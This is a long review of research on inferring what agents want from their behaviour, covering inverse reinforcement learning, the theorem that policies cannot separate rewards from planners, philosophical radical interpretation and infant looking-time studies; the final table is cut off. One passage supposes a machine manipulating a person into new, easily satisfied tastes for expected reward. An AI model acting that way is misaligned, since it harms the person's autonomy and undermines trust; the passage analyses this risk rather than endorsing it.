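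The scoring compares what the demonstrator did with what they could have done. A detour is evidence of an extra goal only if the planner can find a more direct way to achieve the rest of the task. Similarly, suppose someone keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster. The intention "put the mug on the coaster" allows this, but also many movements that tilt the mug. If few of the planner's efficient movements keep the mug upright, the demonstration strongly favours the intention that includes keeping it upright.

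Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on four long tasks with a real robot arm. After three demonstrations, it produced a correct plan in 57 percent of new scenes, compared with 10 percent without the planner's scoring. In a larger set of simulated tasks of moving shapes around a table, it succeeded 59 percent of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22 percent for a vision-language model without the scoring. Most of the benefit came from the planner, and the method only works on tasks that the planner can already carry out.

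### Learning the planner from data

All of these methods require a researcher to guess which bias or limit the agent has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries to learn the bias from data instead. Its example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. An observer who assumes the wrong bias, such as a strong taste for immediate rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

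Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, which took in a maze and a reward function and returned a policy. They then searched for the reward functions that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. No amount of data can separate an arbitrary planner from an arbitrary reward function, so they tried two extra assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the agent's rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes and used those to train the planner. In the other, the observer knew none of the rewards but started with a network trained to copy an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

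The tests covered 12 kinds of simulated agent, including naive and sophisticated discounters and agents that were overconfident about where their moves would take them. The scores below are the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

| Agent | Exact planner, assuming optimal choice | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned without known rewards |
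|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 96 | 91 | 88 |
| Naive discounter with random error | 48 | 99 | 76 |
| Overconfident | 98 | 82 | 87 |
| Overconfident with random error | 9 | 79 | 86 |
| Average of all 12 | 72 | 90 | 86 |

The learned planners did much better on average than the exact planner, but mainly because the exact planner did not allow for random error. For all five biased agents without such error, the exact planner scored higher even though its assumption was wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that these agents usually still reached the best square in the maze, which is enough to reveal its location.

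The network also introduced error because it only approximated good planning. For an optimal agent, the exact planner scored 98 percent and the learned ones about 87 percent. When Shah and colleagues gave the same network a fixed assumption instead of letting it learn, it averaged 67 percent if the assumption was optimal choice and 80 percent if it was Boltzmann choice. Learning the bias therefore helped, but in many cases using a neural network as the planner lowered the score about as much as learning raised it. The version without known rewards scored close to zero unless it started from an optimal planner.

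### Agents that are still learning what they like

Most of these methods assume that an agent chooses the same way over time. But someone who has just moved to a town may try every café before settling on a favourite, and an observer who takes these early visits as signs of preference will be misled. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about the preferences of an agent that is still learning, when the agent sees the rewards but the observer sees only the agent's actions.

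Suppose first that the observer knows only that the newcomer learns well enough for her average regret to shrink towards zero. This means her total regret over T mornings is at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and f(T) is the square root of T, her total regret over 10,000 mornings is at most 100.

The observer can then find her best option simply by guessing each morning that her favourite café is the one she visited the day before. The first guess is arbitrary and loses at most 1 unit. Each later guess loses exactly what she lost the day before, so the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). In a task with several states, the observer guesses that the best action is the one she last took in the same state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

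The observer can't learn how much she likes the other cafés in this way. Suppose she goes to B every morning from the first day. She has no regret if B is worth 1 and the others nothing, or if all the cafés are worth the same. Both explanations fit her behaviour, so any estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of the two cases. The error is the same every morning, so the total error grows in proportion to time.

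The observer can learn more from a newcomer who keeps making mistakes. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second model, she follows the Boltzmann rule using her current estimates of the cafés' values, which converge to the true values. She never stops visiting the worse cafés, so the observer can infer how much worse they are from how often she visits them. Suppose β is 1 and she goes to B on 70 percent of mornings, A on 20 percent and C on 10 percent. The observer takes the logarithms of the ratios between these percentages and concludes that B is worth about 1.25 units more than A, and A about 0.7 more than C. Her early visits, when her estimates were poor, distort the percentages, but they make up a shrinking share of the record.

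If the errors in her own estimates add up to no more than about the square root of T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than the square root of T, so the average error per morning shrinks to zero. The observer must know β, and must also fix the sum of the rewards because adding a constant to all of them wouldn't change her choices. The result applies only after she has tried every option, and the bound is looser if she rarely chooses one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with several states, where the observer estimates Q-values and errors count for less in states that the agent rarely visits.

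Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two conjectures, one for a single state and one for several. In both, an observer watches a Boltzmann learner and tries to match the choice probabilities the agent would have if she knew the true rewards. They conjecture that the observer's total error, measured by the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, can grow as slowly as the square root of T. A proof would also guarantee that the observer can find a Boltzmann learner's best action, which is still an open problem under their assumptions.

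### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

An observer may have records from many people, none of whom acts optimally. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues extended feasible reward sets to this case, using only a stated limit, ε, on how much reward each person loses. A reward function r is feasible if, for every demonstrator k:

(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator k's total under r) ≤ ε_k

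Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the feasible set can only stay the same or shrink. Kim and colleagues prove that the set approaches the right rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. This can also happen when every demonstrator is poor, as long as each badly wrong reward function violates at least one demonstrator's limit.

Kim and colleagues tested the second case in a grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew only one shortcut. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do most often, and nearly all of them ignored any given shortcut. The researchers measured how much reward the truly optimal policy would lose under the inferred rewards. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this loss fell from 0.39 to 0.04 with their method but only from 0.56 to 0.55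 with maximum-entropy IRL.

They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who were each limited to one of five tools. With all five, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. With maximum-entropy IRL, it did so 32 percent of the time on average, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The method still depends on an assumption about rationality, which is now expressed by the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, while one that is too loose rules out very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. To avoid choosing a constant reward function, they pick the one under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the most.

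### What a wrong model costs

No forward model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much small mistakes in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small mistakes in the model can cause large errors in the reward. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

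The proof constructs a demonstrator who is unusually likely to choose exactly the angles that were recorded. These angles are a tiny fraction of the demonstrator's possible actions, so the observer's model is almost right overall, but they are the only actions the observer has seen. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

They also prove a reassuring result. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, under both the true and the assumed policy, to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. In that case:

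expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

Halving the model's error then halves this limit. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, so an observer can't assume it holds.

Hong and colleagues simulated agents that had false beliefs about the effects of their actions or were too short-sighted. Small biases led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the game *Lunar Lander*, in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The more closely the assumed model matched the players, the more accurate the inferred position of the landing pad was. This test is limited because the reward had only one unknown number and the researchers used a policy trained to imitate the players in place of the players themselves.

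Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study the same question without assuming that behaviour singles out one reward function. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice can be wrong about β, and even about the Boltzmann form, and still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies in the environment observed. This works if the agent's most likely actions in each state are the best ones, because the observer ranks actions by how often the agent takes them. The condition fails for the woman who gives in to doughnuts on nine evenings out of ten, since her most likely action is not her best one.

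In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate also show that standard IRL models aren't robust to mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Even a very small mistake about the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This happens because potential shaping adds terms to the reward that cancel only at the agent's true discount factor. At a slightly different one, a small part of each term remains, and if the terms are large enough, the remainder outweighs everything else in the reward function. Hong and colleagues get a less severe result for short-sighted agents, partly because they assume that the data identify a single reward, which rules out the ambiguity from potential shaping.

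If the observer knows the agent's bias, the bias can make the agent's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference.

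The naive agent's walk to the doughnut shop is informative for the same reason. If she had resisted temptation and reached the café, the observer would have learned only that the café was worth at least a certain amount. Because she gave in, the observer also learned that it was worth less than 12 units. But that range depends on k being 1. If k is really 0.5, the same walk implies that the café is worth between 7 and 8 units, and an observer who assumed that k was 1 would have ruled out all of those values.

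## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from rationality

In the doughnut example, the observer could put limits on the café's value only by knowing how impatient the woman was. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without knowing anything about an agent's biases. To make the rest of the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and so can predict what the agent will do in every situation. Watching the agent any longer would add nothing. The observer only has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the policy puts no limits on R.

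### Every reward function fits every policy

A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that if a planner can produce a policy at all, it does so for some reward function. This is true by definition. If rewards can depend on actions, a perfect planner can produce any behaviour, because a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state, and 0 for anything else, makes that behaviour optimal. No behaviour can therefore refute the claim that an agent is perfectly rational. Economists can identify inconsistent shoppers only because they restrict which utility functions a shopper may have.

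An observer can construct three compatible pairs directly from the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate:

- an indifferent planner, which always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else

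Negating both the planner and the reward in any compatible pair (p, R) gives another compatible pair. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. An agent with exactly opposite preferences and a planner that reverses them would therefore act in the same way.

Suppose the woman walks to café B every morning, even when roadworks make it 10 minutes further than A instead of the usual 4. An ordinary explanation is that B's coffee is worth 5 units more to her, so B is the better choice on normal mornings, and that she keeps going there out of habit during the roadworks. The last two columns of this table show which café would be better for her under each explanation.

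| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | Normal mornings | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | B's coffee, by 5 units, and less walking | Picks the better café on normal mornings and repeats the choice during roadworks | B | A |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Walks to B whatever she wants | Either | Either |
| Greedy | To walk to B | Does what she most wants to do at that moment | B | B |
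| Anti-greedy | Not to walk to B | Does what she least wants to do at that moment | A | A |
| Habit, reversed | A's coffee, by 5 units, and more walking | Picks the worse café on normal mornings and repeats the choice during roadworks | A | B |

All five explanations predict the same walks, but every possible set of instructions for a robot that chooses for her follows from at least one of them. Watching her in more environments wouldn't help, because her policy already specifies what she would do there. The ambiguity is therefore worse than it would be if she chose perfectly, since an observer could then often reduce it by changing the environment.

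*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can separate this theory from Einstein's, but physicists can use either one because the predictions are the same. The choice between explanations of a person's preferences, however, matters as soon as somebody acts on it. A reader's comment on the essay describes a person who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. The person may prefer not to drink coffee but be unable to wake up without it, or may be making a mistake by avoiding heroin, since people who try it tend to want more. Either explanation fits the behaviour, given a suitable model of irrationality.

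### Half the worst possible regret

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who can't identify the reward also can't find a policy that is reasonably good under all the candidate rewards. They use a result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies robots with unreliable reward signals. In one example, a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower is good or the sensor is broken. The unknown corruption plays the same role as an unknown planner.

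The proof compares a reward function R with its opposite, −R. Whatever a policy gains under R it loses under −R, so for any policy:

regret under R + regret under −R = best possible total under R − worst possible total under R

The two regrets add up to the whole gap between best and worst, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the bound, in which Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π under reward R:

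max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over all policies π′ and rewards R of Reg(π′, R)

Suppose a robot picks one of two cafés for the woman once, and each café could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The most it can lose is 2 units, by picking a café worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss in that case to 1 unit, whichever café is better, and no policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

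Ruling out a few reward functions does not necessarily help. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for any sufficiently varied set of possible rewards. In its simplest case, one of two states is good and the agent doesn't know which, so it can do no better than alternate between them and lose half the attainable reward. But these are worst-case results, so they don't show that a large loss is likely. An observer with good reason to think that −R is improbable could safely act on R.

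### Why simplicity does not settle it

The degenerate pairs seem contrived, which is an obvious reason to doubt them. In other fields, observers handle contrived theories with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. In a standard prior based on this measure, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the true pair were 100 bits shorter than every rival, an observer could be practically certain of it.

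Their argument that this will not happen starts with the shortest program for any compatible pair. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for the policy. Another instruction turns the policy into an indifferent planner, and one more attaches a reward of zero. The resulting program for the indifferent pair is only these few instructions longer than the original. Similar additions produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. In most programming languages, a greedy planner is a short loop that checks each action and keeps the best.

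If the additions never take more than c bits, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. Reversing a pair takes two minus signs, so the true pair and its reverse are also within c bits of each other. Both results are proven for any language with a known c. The claim that c is small in every "reasonable" language is a judgement, because nobody has formally defined "reasonable".

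The proofs also do not establish whether the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this with three informal arguments.

First, the true pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's wants and planner would imply how much the person loses to each such bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. The agent loses nothing under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and loses the same amount at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

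Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the policy may not contain enough information to identify which actions are mistakes. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

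Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to wants.

A person's policy is also very complex, which weakens the argument from biases. Suppose the woman's brain computes her actions from something like a reward function. The shortest program for her policy might then run the true planner on the true reward. If so, every degenerate program would have to contain that program plus a few extra instructions, and the true pair would be the simplest.

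Even then, the true pair would be shorter by only a few bits. If the two minus signs add 2 bits in total, the true pair would be only four times as probable as its reverse. In another language, the reverse could be shorter. Control engineers, for example, often write planners that minimise a cost. The same code describes either a sensible agent that avoids costs or a perverse agent that seeks low rewards, depending on whether the observer treats the numbers as bad or good for the agent, so both descriptions are equally long.

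### Objections to the measure of simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their argument fails in some languages. For example, a language could use the symbol 0 for the true pair and require an extremely long program for every other pair. A pair's complexity in any two languages differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. An observer could exploit this gap in the argument only by already knowing which pair is true.

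Conference reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft gave the size of c as one of their main complaints. If c is 20 bits, two explanations of "comparable" complexity can differ in probability by a factor of about a million. One reviewer asked for an upper limit on c and thought the assumption about the complexity of the true pair was unjustified, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's written reply convincing and raised the paper's score. In the later version, they call the claim a conjecture and still give no limit. The same reviewer thought the regret bound added little to the one from Everitt and colleagues, and that the simplicity argument was the main contribution.

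Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about people without any experiments on them, and that existing methods often perform well even when they don't recover the true reward. This objection is reasonable when a machine only needs to copy a competent person, but weaker when the machine has to correct a person's mistakes, because it then needs to know which actions are mistakes.

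Other measures of simplicity don't help much. A measure that also counts running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, because a greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for each action it considers. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a planner that avoids this by reading the reward function's code, detecting that it contains a policy and running that policy once. The indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy itself, so this measure doesn't penalise it.

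Limiting only the planner's complexity or only the reward's also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that explains half the situations with the indifferent pair and the other half with the greedy pair, since the mixture divides the complexity between planner and reward.

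### Other kinds of evidence

Real observers see only some of an agent's actions, and simplicity helps them predict the rest. The shortest program that fits the woman's walks so far may well contain numbers for the value of each coffee and each minute of walking, and it may correctly predict what she will do when a third café opens. But an observer could use the same program as an indifferent planner, attach a reward of zero and make identical predictions. The program's correct predictions therefore don't show that its numbers represent what she wants.

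An observer can avoid the theorem by restricting the possible planners. For example, an observer who knows that the agent discounts hyperbolically at a certain rate can exclude the indifferent planner, as in the models of biased agents described earlier. But the observer can't use the policy to justify this restriction. Even Shah and colleagues, who learned the planner from data, needed extra assumptions.

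Asking the woman what she wants does not by itself solve the problem, because her answers are also part of her policy. Her saying "I should have gone to A" is evidence of a mistake only if she is usually sincere and knows what she wants. A planner that made her say the opposite of what she thought would produce the same words from the opposite preferences.

Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions differs from evidence about what it does, because two processes can produce the same policy in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a full house that only four tens could beat. Four tens are unlikely, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and rely on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and rely on his confidence, which suggests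 that he has the tens. In this hand, the two explanations imply exactly opposite reward functions.

Reading Alice's algorithm might settle the question. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 percent. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

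### Assumptions that people share

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and which behaviour counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

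In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a machine needs few of these assumptions. People would label a few examples, such as cases of the anchoring bias, to help the machine identify human preferences.

People who agree about someone's preferences share assumptions, but those assumptions may be incomplete or wrong. If almost everyone would say that the woman walks to B from habit, a machine that copies this judgement will at least serve her as a thoughtful friend would. Where people disagree, as they did about the Allais paradox, the machine has to follow somebody's view. Asking the woman doesn't always help, because what people report about their values can change with the order of the questions.

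Agreement is also a poor guide when a machine can change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can manipulate a person into pursuing new goals. An observer who assumes the person's rationality is constant will conclude that the person now wants these goals, but one who allows for manipulation can keep the original reward function and say that the person now acts badly according to it.

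Even a small probability on the first explanation can lead the machine to manipulate the person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serving the person's present tastes is worth 10 units. Giving the person tastes that are very easy to satisfy would be worth 1,000 units if the new tastes count and 5 units by the old ones. If the machine assigns a 1 percent chance that the new tastes count, manipulation has an expected value of about 15 units, so the machine will choose it. To prevent this, its designers would need an assumption about which influences on a person are legitimate.

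### Charity and radical interpretation

Philosophers of language had already studied a version of this problem in which the agent's language is also unknown. Donald Davidson's answer was a principle of charity, by which an interpreter should find a speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson write in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that Davidson took such principles to be part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, not just useful guesses about how people behave.

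Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his history and the workings of his brain, but nothing about his beliefs, desires or language. Lewis isn't offering a practical method. He wants to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes and desires certain things. His answer is that the beliefs and desires must fit six principles drawn from the common-sense theory of persons. Two of them bear directly on the split between wants and rationality:

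- Rationalization requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action has the highest expected utility of those available to him.
- Charity requires Karl to believe and desire what he ought to, by our standards, with allowances for his circumstances. Roughly, people with our basic values and ways of learning would have ended up with similar beliefs and desires if they had lived his life. He may still have learned to like raw eel.

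Rationalization rules out three explanations of the woman's walks. Under the indifferent explanation, she has no reason to go to B; under the anti-greedy explanation, she has a reason not to; and under the reversed explanation, she chooses the worse café every normal morning. But Rationalization favours the greedy explanation, under which she never makes a mistake, over the habit explanation, under which she chooses badly during roadworks. Only Charity counts against the greedy explanation, because hardly anyone wants to walk to one particular café regardless of the coffee or the distance.

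Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention a similar objection from the philosopher Williams. He argues that the facts available to an observer also fit an agent who cares only about its immediate surroundings.

Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that readers often exaggerate how much rationality Lewis requires. Lewis later wrote that common sense credits people with only "a modicum of rationality", so an agent can make mistakes and still have beliefs and desires. He also admitted in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had described the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not a unique being. Comparing an agent with other people leaves more room for the agent to make mistakes. If a state leads most people to seek out good coffee cheaply, it may count as a desire for good coffee even in somebody who keeps walking to the wrong café.

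Lewis declared that if anyone proved that all the known principles allowed two perfect but different solutions, this would only show that some principle was still missing. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that their normative assumptions are such missing principles. The two positions are compatible, because Lewis's observer starts with the six principles and far more information than a policy. Lewis takes the extra assumptions to be part of the meaning of "belief" and "desire", while Armstrong and Mindermann treat them as further information that a designer has to give a machine. On either view, a machine that lacks the common-sense theory of persons needs these assumptions.

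Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that Lewis's principles can determine what a person believes and wants from their behaviour. They point out that three charitable interpreters with different values would interpret the same person in three ways. They take the strongest version of Lewis's argument to rest on a theorem by Ethan Bolker, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. But an observer who sees only Karl's movements doesn't know his preferences. They argue that any approach based on existing decision theory must leave the person's beliefs and desires undetermined, fail to apply to ordinary people, or rely on information that the observer can't have. Elliott defends Lewis and calls it a myth that Lewis's view relies on such theorems.

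### What makes an attribution wrong

Davidson holds that an interpretation is wrong if it makes a person more foolish or mistaken than the evidence requires. Several interpretations may be equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this indeterminacy as the absence of any uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Lewis holds that an attribution is wrong if another fits the facts and principles better. There may be no single right answer when every solution is a compromise, and he suggests that a compulsive thief's confused desires are such a case. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume instead that there is a fact about what a person wants, which an interpreter could miss.

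Daniel Dennett's intentional stance puts more weight on prediction. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* quotes his description of an observer who decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The stance works well for a program that plays Go and poorly for a planet, whose path is easier to predict from physics. By this standard, an attribution is wrong if it leads to bad predictions. Prediction can't distinguish the five explanations of the café walks, so choosing between them depends on Dennett's requirement that the agent have the desires it ought to have.

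The essay distinguishes Dennett's stance from a "preference stance", which an observer takes to satisfy a person's wants, without assuming that the person is rational. It argues that people take this stance towards one another by instinct, using an evolved capacity for empathy. Explanations in human terms therefore feel simple to people, even though they may be complex for a machine without that capacity. On this view, a person has no preferences independent of a stance, and a machine could predict human behaviour perfectly, conclude that people are fully rational and not be wrong.

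A reader of the essay objects in a comment that this confuses a measurement with the thing measured. A temperature scale could give hotter objects lower numbers, but some objects would still be hotter than others. In the same way, a person really does like some things more than others, whatever numbers an observer assigns. But anyone can check which of two objects is hotter by putting them in contact and seeing which way the heat flows, and we have no similar test for preferences. Such a test would have to measure liking in the brain, and a neuroscientist could build it only by first deciding which brain activity counts as liking, which is the same problem as Alice's unlabelled variables.

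## How infants attribute goals and expect efficient action

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they did not learn from observation. Psychologists have looked for such assumptions in infants. A six-month-old has had little time to watch people and understands almost nothing they say. If it expects an unfamiliar cartoon ball to take the shortest path to a goal, the infant probably had some general expectation about agents before the experiment began.

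### What looking time can show

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. Most of these experiments use habituation, which means showing an infant similar events until it loses interest and then showing it something different. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, used this procedure:

1. The infant sits on a parent's lap in front of a screen. The parent keeps their eyes closed so as not to influence the infant.
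2. Each trial repeats a short animation until the infant looks away for 2 seconds in a row or has looked for 60 seconds in total.
3. The test begins once the infant's looking over the last three trials adds up to less than half of its looking over the first three.
4. The infant sees two test events in turn, three times each, and the researchers compare the average looking times.

In violation-of-expectation tests, researchers treat longer looking as a sign that an event surprised the infant. On its own, longer looking at one of two events shows only that the infant can tell them apart. The infant may look longer at an event because it is unexpected, looks new or has faster movement. Infants sometimes prefer a familiar sight. In the most influential account of these preferences, Hunter and Ames propose that infants shift from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones. *ManyBabies 5*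 (Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues, 2023) describes a large planned test of this shift across many laboratories.

Researchers therefore add a control group, which sees the same test events after a slightly different first phase. If only one group looks longer at a test event, the difference must come from something the infants took from the first phase, not from the event's appearance alone.

### Two toys and a hand

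*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes a much-copied test of this kind, which the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In some trials the hand took its old path and grasped the other toy, and in others it took a new path to the original toy.

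Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand took the familiar path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the original toy. Five-month-olds showed this pattern more weakly. Nine-month-olds did not show it when an arm-sized object, rather than a hand, touched the toy. Infants therefore seem to connect a hand more strongly with what it grasps than with where it goes.

In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) points out that this falls short of understanding a goal. The infants may have noticed only that the reaches ended differently, without thinking that the hand moved in order to get the toy. His example of a goal-directed action is a person pulling the cork from a wine bottle, which we would not expect if the bottle were empty or all the glasses were already full. To find out whether infants see an action as a means to an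 end, a researcher has to change the surroundings so that the action is no longer needed.

### A ball that keeps jumping

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed 12-month-olds an animation in which one ball repeatedly jumped over an obstacle and came to rest beside another ball. After the infants had habituated, the researchers removed the obstacle. In one test event the ball jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the second ball.

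The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump. They had already seen it many times, so a preference for new sights would have made them look at it less. A control group saw the same jumps in the first phase, but with the obstacle behind the moving ball, where it blocked nothing. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, so a preference for familiar sights or for jumping can't explain the first group's reaction either. Csibra reports the same results at nine months.

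Infants interpret the actions of human hands in a similar way. Woodward and Sommerville showed 12-month-olds a hand opening one of two transparent boxes and taking out a toy. The researchers then swapped the toys between the boxes. The infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, as though they expected it to go to the box that now held the original toy. When the toys had been in front of the boxes, so that opening a box was pointless, infants showed no such expectation.

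In both experiments the infants saw the agent reach its goal, but Csibra and his colleagues also tested 12-month-olds with a chase that had no visible ending. A small ball slipped through a narrow gap, and a big ball following it had to go around. When the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. Another group saw the small ball stop, and looked longer if the big ball went past it instead of stopping beside it. The infants seem to have inferred the big ball's goal without ever seeing the ball achieve it.

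### Low and high jumps at six months

A simpler explanation of these results is that infants might not expect efficiency, and might know only that agents go straight to things when nothing is in the way. Liu and Spelke tested this explanation with jumps that were never straight. A red ball with eyes and a smile jumped over a barrier to reach a blue cone. In the first phase, the barriers varied in height and the ball always cleared them by the same small margin. In the test, a much lower barrier dropped into its path, and the ball made either a new low jump, just high enough to clear it, or a familiar high one.

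Twenty infants, averaging just under six months old, looked at the high jump for an average of 16.2 seconds and at the low one for 11.4. To check that they didn't just like high or fast jumps, Liu and Spelke showed another 20 infants the same movements with every barrier on the far side of the cone. This group looked at the high jump for 11.2 seconds and the low one for 12.8, not a significant difference. The contrast between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), and leaving out one unusual infant raised the p-value to 0.08.

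Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, repeated the first of these experiments over video calls. The 27 infants watched at home on a laptop or tablet, and looked for 19.7 seconds at the high jump and 14.1 seconds at the low one. This supports the basic effect, but not at six months, because the infants were ten months old on average. The replication was not fully independent, because Liu was also one of the researchers. It also did not include an agent that had acted inefficiently.

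Two recent experiments found the effect with other animations. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent chose the less efficient of two ways to reach the same goal. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer at an unnecessary detour than at a direct approach. The data were over 300 times more probable under the hypothesis that infants look longer at such detours than under the hypothesis that they don't.

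### An agent that was inefficient from the start

An agent that wastes effort may be clumsy, or it may want something else. Four groups of infants watched agents that took a roundabout path when nothing was in their way:

| Experiment | Age | What changed before the test | Test events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues, control group | 12 months | An obstacle that had blocked nothing disappeared | Jump or straight path | No expectation of efficiency |
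| Skerry and colleagues, fifth experiment | 3 months | A barrier that had blocked nothing disappeared | Arched or straight reach | No expectation of efficiency |
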